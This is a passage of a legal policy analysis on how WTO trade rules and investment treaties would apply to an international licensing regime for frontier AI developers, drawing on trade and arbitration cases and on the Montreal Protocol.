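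Nobody is likely to dispute the importance of preventing a catastrophe. It will be harder to show that a licence prevents one while evaluations cannot certify that a model is safe. However, WTO judges accepted that a policy's benefits might take time to appear in a 2007 dispute over Brazil's ban on importing retreaded tyres, which it had imposed for health and environmental reasons.

Even a necessary measure must not discriminate arbitrarily between countries in similar conditions. The United States failed this test in the gambling case. The judges accepted that it was protecting public morals, but it could not show that its ban also applied to American companies taking bets on horse races.

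The United States also lost a 1998 case over its refusal to import shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The judges objected partly because the ban covered shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boats came from uncertified countries. They accepted a more flexible version of the policy in 2001. The plan to certify countries instead of firms could meet the same objection unless it gave careful developers from uncertified countries some way to enter the market.

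### Exceptions for security

A separate exception lets a country take action it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests. It applies only in certain situations, such as war or another "emergency in international relations". Governments have long disagreed about whether a tribunal may review a country's use of this exception.

A WTO panel first decided the question in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), under the equivalent exception for goods. Russia had stopped trucks and trains from carrying Ukrainian goods across its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and it argued that the panel had no power to examine its reasons. The panel held that:

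- A tribunal decides for itself whether an emergency exists. Armed conflict and severe international tension can qualify, but ordinary political or economic disputes do not.
- The country defines its own essential security interests, but must do so in good faith and explain them clearly enough.
- The country also judges what is necessary, as long as the measure has a plausible connection with those interests.

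Russia successfully invoked the World Trade Organization's security exception because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency in international relations. The United States failed when it used the same exception to defend its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. Panels ruled in 2022 that a global glut of the two metals was not such an emergency. The American government rejected the rulings and maintains that it alone can judge its security.

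The exception fits AI licensing badly because it covers emergencies in relations between states. A dangerous model from a careless developer may be an emergency, but not one of that kind. A country could more easily use the exception against a hostile rival than against a friendly country with lax rules, although the danger might be the same. GATS also allows action under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security, so a Security Council resolution requiring licences would solve much of the problem, but any of the five permanent members could veto it.

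### Refusing a developer from a non-party

Suppose country P has joined the licensing agreement and has promised full market access for computer services. Developer D is from country N, which belongs to the WTO but not to the agreement. D sells online access to a frontier model without a licence, and P blocks the service. The likely result depends on why D has no licence.

| Why D has no licence | Likely result under GATS |
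|---|---|
| Only developers from parties can apply | P breaches most-favoured-nation treatment and probably market access, and would struggle to justify excluding a careful developer |
| D could apply to P's authority but has not | P is probably within the rules, if its own developers need the same licence |
| D applied, but N will not admit inspectors | P has a reasonable defence if it cannot check D in another way |
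| P bars every developer from N as a security threat | P needs a real emergency in its relations with N |

P should therefore accept applications from anywhere. It could recognise licences from other parties' authorities to save work, but GATS would require it to give N a chance to show that N's licences should be recognised too.

The inspection case is the most difficult. N's lawyers would say that P could test D's model in P's own laboratory, which would restrict trade less than a ban. P could answer that a test would not show whether D's staff might steal the weights. But D will keep the weights in N whether or not P's citizens may use the model, so the ban does little directly to protect the weights. P would have to argue that losing customers gives D and its government a reason to admit inspectors.

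The European Union is debating a similar rule for telecoms and computer suppliers. The Commission could designate countries that pose cybersecurity concerns, and suppliers established in those countries, or with certain links to them, would count as high-risk (Van den Bossche, *Preliminary Thoughts on the European Commission Proposal for the Cybersecurity Act 2.0*, 2026). *Banning EU cyber suppliers would breach WTO rules, legal opinion says* (MLex, 2026) reports Geraldo Vidigal's view that the plan discriminates by country, ownership or control when milder measures are available. A law firm asked for his opinion, so it may not be neutral, but the same objection would apply if P barred every developer from N.

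Losing a WTO case might not harm P much. P would usually have to change the rule or face trade sanctions, but it wouldn't have to compensate for past losses. Antigua asked for the right to impose $3.4 billion a year in sanctions over the gambling ban and was allowed $21 million a year. The Appellate Body has also had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a country that loses before a panel can often block the ruling by appealing. N would be more likely to retaliate on its own, for example by refusing P's models.

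### How the ozone treaty treated outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. Members had to stop importing the main chemicals from those countries in 1990, and later had to stop exporting to them too. No country challenged these rules at the WTO. Every UN member eventually joined the treaty, although money to help poorer countries change their factories was probably as important as the trade limits.

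The protocol also let members trade with a non-party if they decided together that it complied fully with the treaty's controls and it had supplied data to prove this. Trade therefore depended on what a country did rather than whether it had signed, which makes the rule easier to defend under trade law. A similar exception would suit an AI agreement, which could allow trade with a non-party whose licensing met the common standard.

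The comparison with the ozone treaty is weaker for border enforcement. Customs officers can find a cylinder of refrigerant, but a user can often reach a foreign model through a private network connection. The treaty's members also considered restricting products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues suggest banning imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. Such a ban would be at least as hard to enforce, because inspectors cannot tell from a finished car which model helped design it.

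WTO members can also waive WTO rules. In 2003 they granted a waiver to countries that wanted to stop trading rough diamonds with anyone outside the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep rebel groups from selling diamonds. A similar waiver for AI would protect parties to a licensing agreement better than arguing that an exception applies. But the WTO normally grants waivers by consensus, so a member that has a frontier developer and hasn't joined the agreement could block one.

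### When a developer can sue

Most investment treaties entitle foreign investors to fair and equitable treatment and to compensation for expropriation. A government can expropriate a business without taking the property if it makes the business almost worthless, for instance by withdrawing a permit.

A developer that has never invested in a country will often have no claim under an investment treaty when the country refuses it a licence. Gáspár-Szilágyi, in *When the Dragon comes Home to Roost*, studied the 25 investment treaties between China and EU countries and found that most do not protect investors before they enter the country. A developer that had already built a data centre and then lost its licence would be in a stronger position. Its rights would also depend on the treaty's age, since older Chinese treaties offer no arbitration or allow it only over the amount of compensation.

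Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, which have no investment treaty with each other, so a developer from one cannot bring a treaty claim directly against the other. It might still sue through a subsidiary in a third country. After Australia proposed plain packaging for cigarettes, Philip Morris moved ownership of its Australian business to Hong Kong and brought a claim from there. A tribunal dismissed the claim in 2015 because the company had reorganised when it could already foresee the dispute. A claim by a developer that had long owned its business through Singapore would be harder to dismiss.

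Three cases suggest how tribunals would treat a refused or revoked licence.

In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), a Spanish company ran a hazardous waste site near Hermosillo under a permit that had to be renewed every year. In 1998 regulators refused to renew it, citing breaches of its conditions. The tribunal found that the breaches were minor and that the real reason was political opposition to the site. It held that the refusal was disproportionate and amounted to expropriation, and that the regulator had treated the company unfairly. Mexico had to pay about $5.5 million plus interest. Issuing a short licence therefore does not free a government to refuse to renew it for any reason it chooses.

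*Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016) is much more encouraging for regulators. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80% of cigarette packets and limited each brand to a single variety. The tribunal held that this was a valid use of the state's power to protect public health, not expropriation, and that the company still had a substantial business. It also held that Uruguay could rely on evidence gathered by the World Health Organization and did not have to do its own research. A majority of the tribunal also rejected the claim of unfair treatment. A small country could rely on an international body's assessment of an AI model in the same way, though the evidence that smoking kills is far stronger than the evidence that frontier AI is dangerous.

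*Global Telecom v. Canada* (2020) concerned foreign ownership of a licence holder. An Egyptian company had paid for most of a new Canadian mobile network, which bought its spectrum licences in 2008. When Canada relaxed its limits on foreign ownership, the company applied to take voting control, but it withdrew the application after a long national security review and later sold its stake. It complained about the review and about rules that stopped the network from selling its licences to the largest operators. The tribunal had no jurisdiction over the claim of unequal treatment, because Canada had reserved the right to treat foreigners differently in this industry. It dismissed the remaining claims, with one arbitrator partly dissenting.

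Canada's victory supports the idea that a licensing authority may examine who controls a developer and restrict the transfer of its licence. The authority would be safest publishing those rules before anyone invests. Suspending a foreign developer after a serious loss of control over its models would probably be lawful too. Revoking its licence over a minor late report, when a domestic rival received only a warning for the same fault, would closely resemble the facts of *Tecmed*.

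Investment claims can make a policy expensive even if the state eventually wins. When Germany brought forward the closure of its nuclear plants, the Swedish energy company Vattenfall claimed €4.7 billion. UNCTAD's *Sweden*, a list of investment cases, puts the settlement at €1.425 billion. A treaty that halted frontier training altogether could bring similar claims from foreign owners of data centres.

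### Huawei's case against Sweden

The most relevant dispute, Huawei's arbitration claim over Sweden's 5G restrictions, is still undecided. In October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred companies that won new 5G frequencies from installing Huawei or ZTE products in the central functions of their networks. It also gave them until 1 January 2025 to remove existing Huawei and ZTE products from the equipment they would use for 5G. Huawei's *Request for Arbitration* (2022) calls the security concerns unsubstantiated and alleges unfair treatment, discrimination and expropriation. The company is seeking 5.2 billion kronor, about $569 million by UNCTAD's conversion.

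Sweden objected that Huawei owned its Swedish business through a Dutch company, according to *Procedural Order No. 3* (2023) from ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. The tribunal declined to deal with objections in a separate first stage. It held a hearing in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024, and ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) set June 2025 as the deadline for the last submissions, on costs. The Swedish National China Centre's *Can Sweden's new public procurement legislation mitigate China risk* (2026) reports that Huawei lost at every level of the Swedish courts and that the arbitration was still under way.

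Huawei may find it hard to win, because tribunals tend to respect security judgments made in good faith. But Sweden named two companies instead of setting a test that any supplier could pass or fail, and a licence should avoid singling out companies in this way. A ruling against Sweden would make governments more cautious about excluding foreign developers on the basis of secret intelligence.

Similar claims are appearing elsewhere. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* reports that the Chinese company Wingtech threatened arbitration after the Dutch government intervened in its chip subsidiary, Nexperia. Customers can also sue, under national law. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (Xu, 2026) reports that a Copenhagen court ordered Denmark to compensate the network operator TDC NET for having to remove Huawei equipment.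 The court considered that the removal went beyond regulation. A hospital that had to replace an unlicensed model might make the same argument.

### What the drafters could do

Negotiators could reduce these risks with five provisions, none of which removes them completely.

| Provision | What it would do | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Objective criteria | Make it harder to claim that officials acted arbitrarily | Judging a safety case still takes discretion |
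| Equal treatment | Give foreign and domestic developers the same tests | Inspectors may be unable to reach a foreign developer |
| Reasons and appeal | Show that the authority decided fairly | Some evidence will be secret |
| Conflict clause | Let the licensing agreement override other treaties | Non-parties keep their existing rights |
| Carve-out from investor claims | Stop developers from seeking damages over licences | Older investment treaties and national courts |

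Equal treatment would also make some domestic exemptions risky. If a country exempted its own state laboratories or universities but required licences from foreign developers selling similar models, it could face the problem the United States had with horse racing. An exemption for models that never leave the military is easier to defend, because nobody is selling them.

If the licensing authority relies on secret evidence, it could compromise by giving the developer a summary and letting a lawyer with security clearance challenge the details before a judge. Foreign developers may not trust a lawyer whom the host government has cleared, but this is better than giving them no explanation.

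The USMCA offers a model for a conflict clause. Article 1.3, in the text published by the World Trade Institute, lets members carry out certain environmental treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, despite their trade obligations, as long as the members' main purpose isn't to restrict trade. A draft of the WTO's *Agreement on Electronic Commerce*, leaked in 2024, instead preserves all existing WTO rights. Under an AI agreement that copied this draft, trade law would prevail in any conflict.

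Under the general law of treaties, even the stronger clause binds only countries that accept it. If P and N both belong to the WTO but only P joins the licensing agreement, N can still rely on GATS. The clause would work well between parties to the licensing agreement, where conflicts are least likely, but it would not resolve conflicts over developers from non-party countries, the developers that worry negotiators most.

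An AI agreement could let governments block investor claims over licensing decisions, as the CPTPP already does for tobacco controls. It could also state that this provision changes existing investment treaties between its parties. Treaties with non-parties would need separate renegotiation. Ending them would not help quickly, since many protect existing investments for another ten or twenty years after termination.

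Schreuer (2026) considers this kind of clash in an opinion on the EU's cybersecurity plan and China's investment treaties. According to EU Reporter, Schreuer warns that member states could face compensation claims from Chinese investors. Gaillard Banifatemi Shelbaya Disputes, which represents Huawei against Sweden, commissioned the opinion. The warning is still worth taking seriously, because a country generally cannot excuse breaking one treaty by citing a promise it made to someone else.

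A complete carve-out would also remove a useful check on governments that revoke a foreign developer's licence to help a domestic rival, because the developer could turn only to that government's courts. The agreement could instead let the developer ask an international panel to restore its licence, without a right to damages. The government would then risk having its decision reversed but not having to pay billions of dollars, so it would have less reason to hesitate before suspending a dangerous developer.
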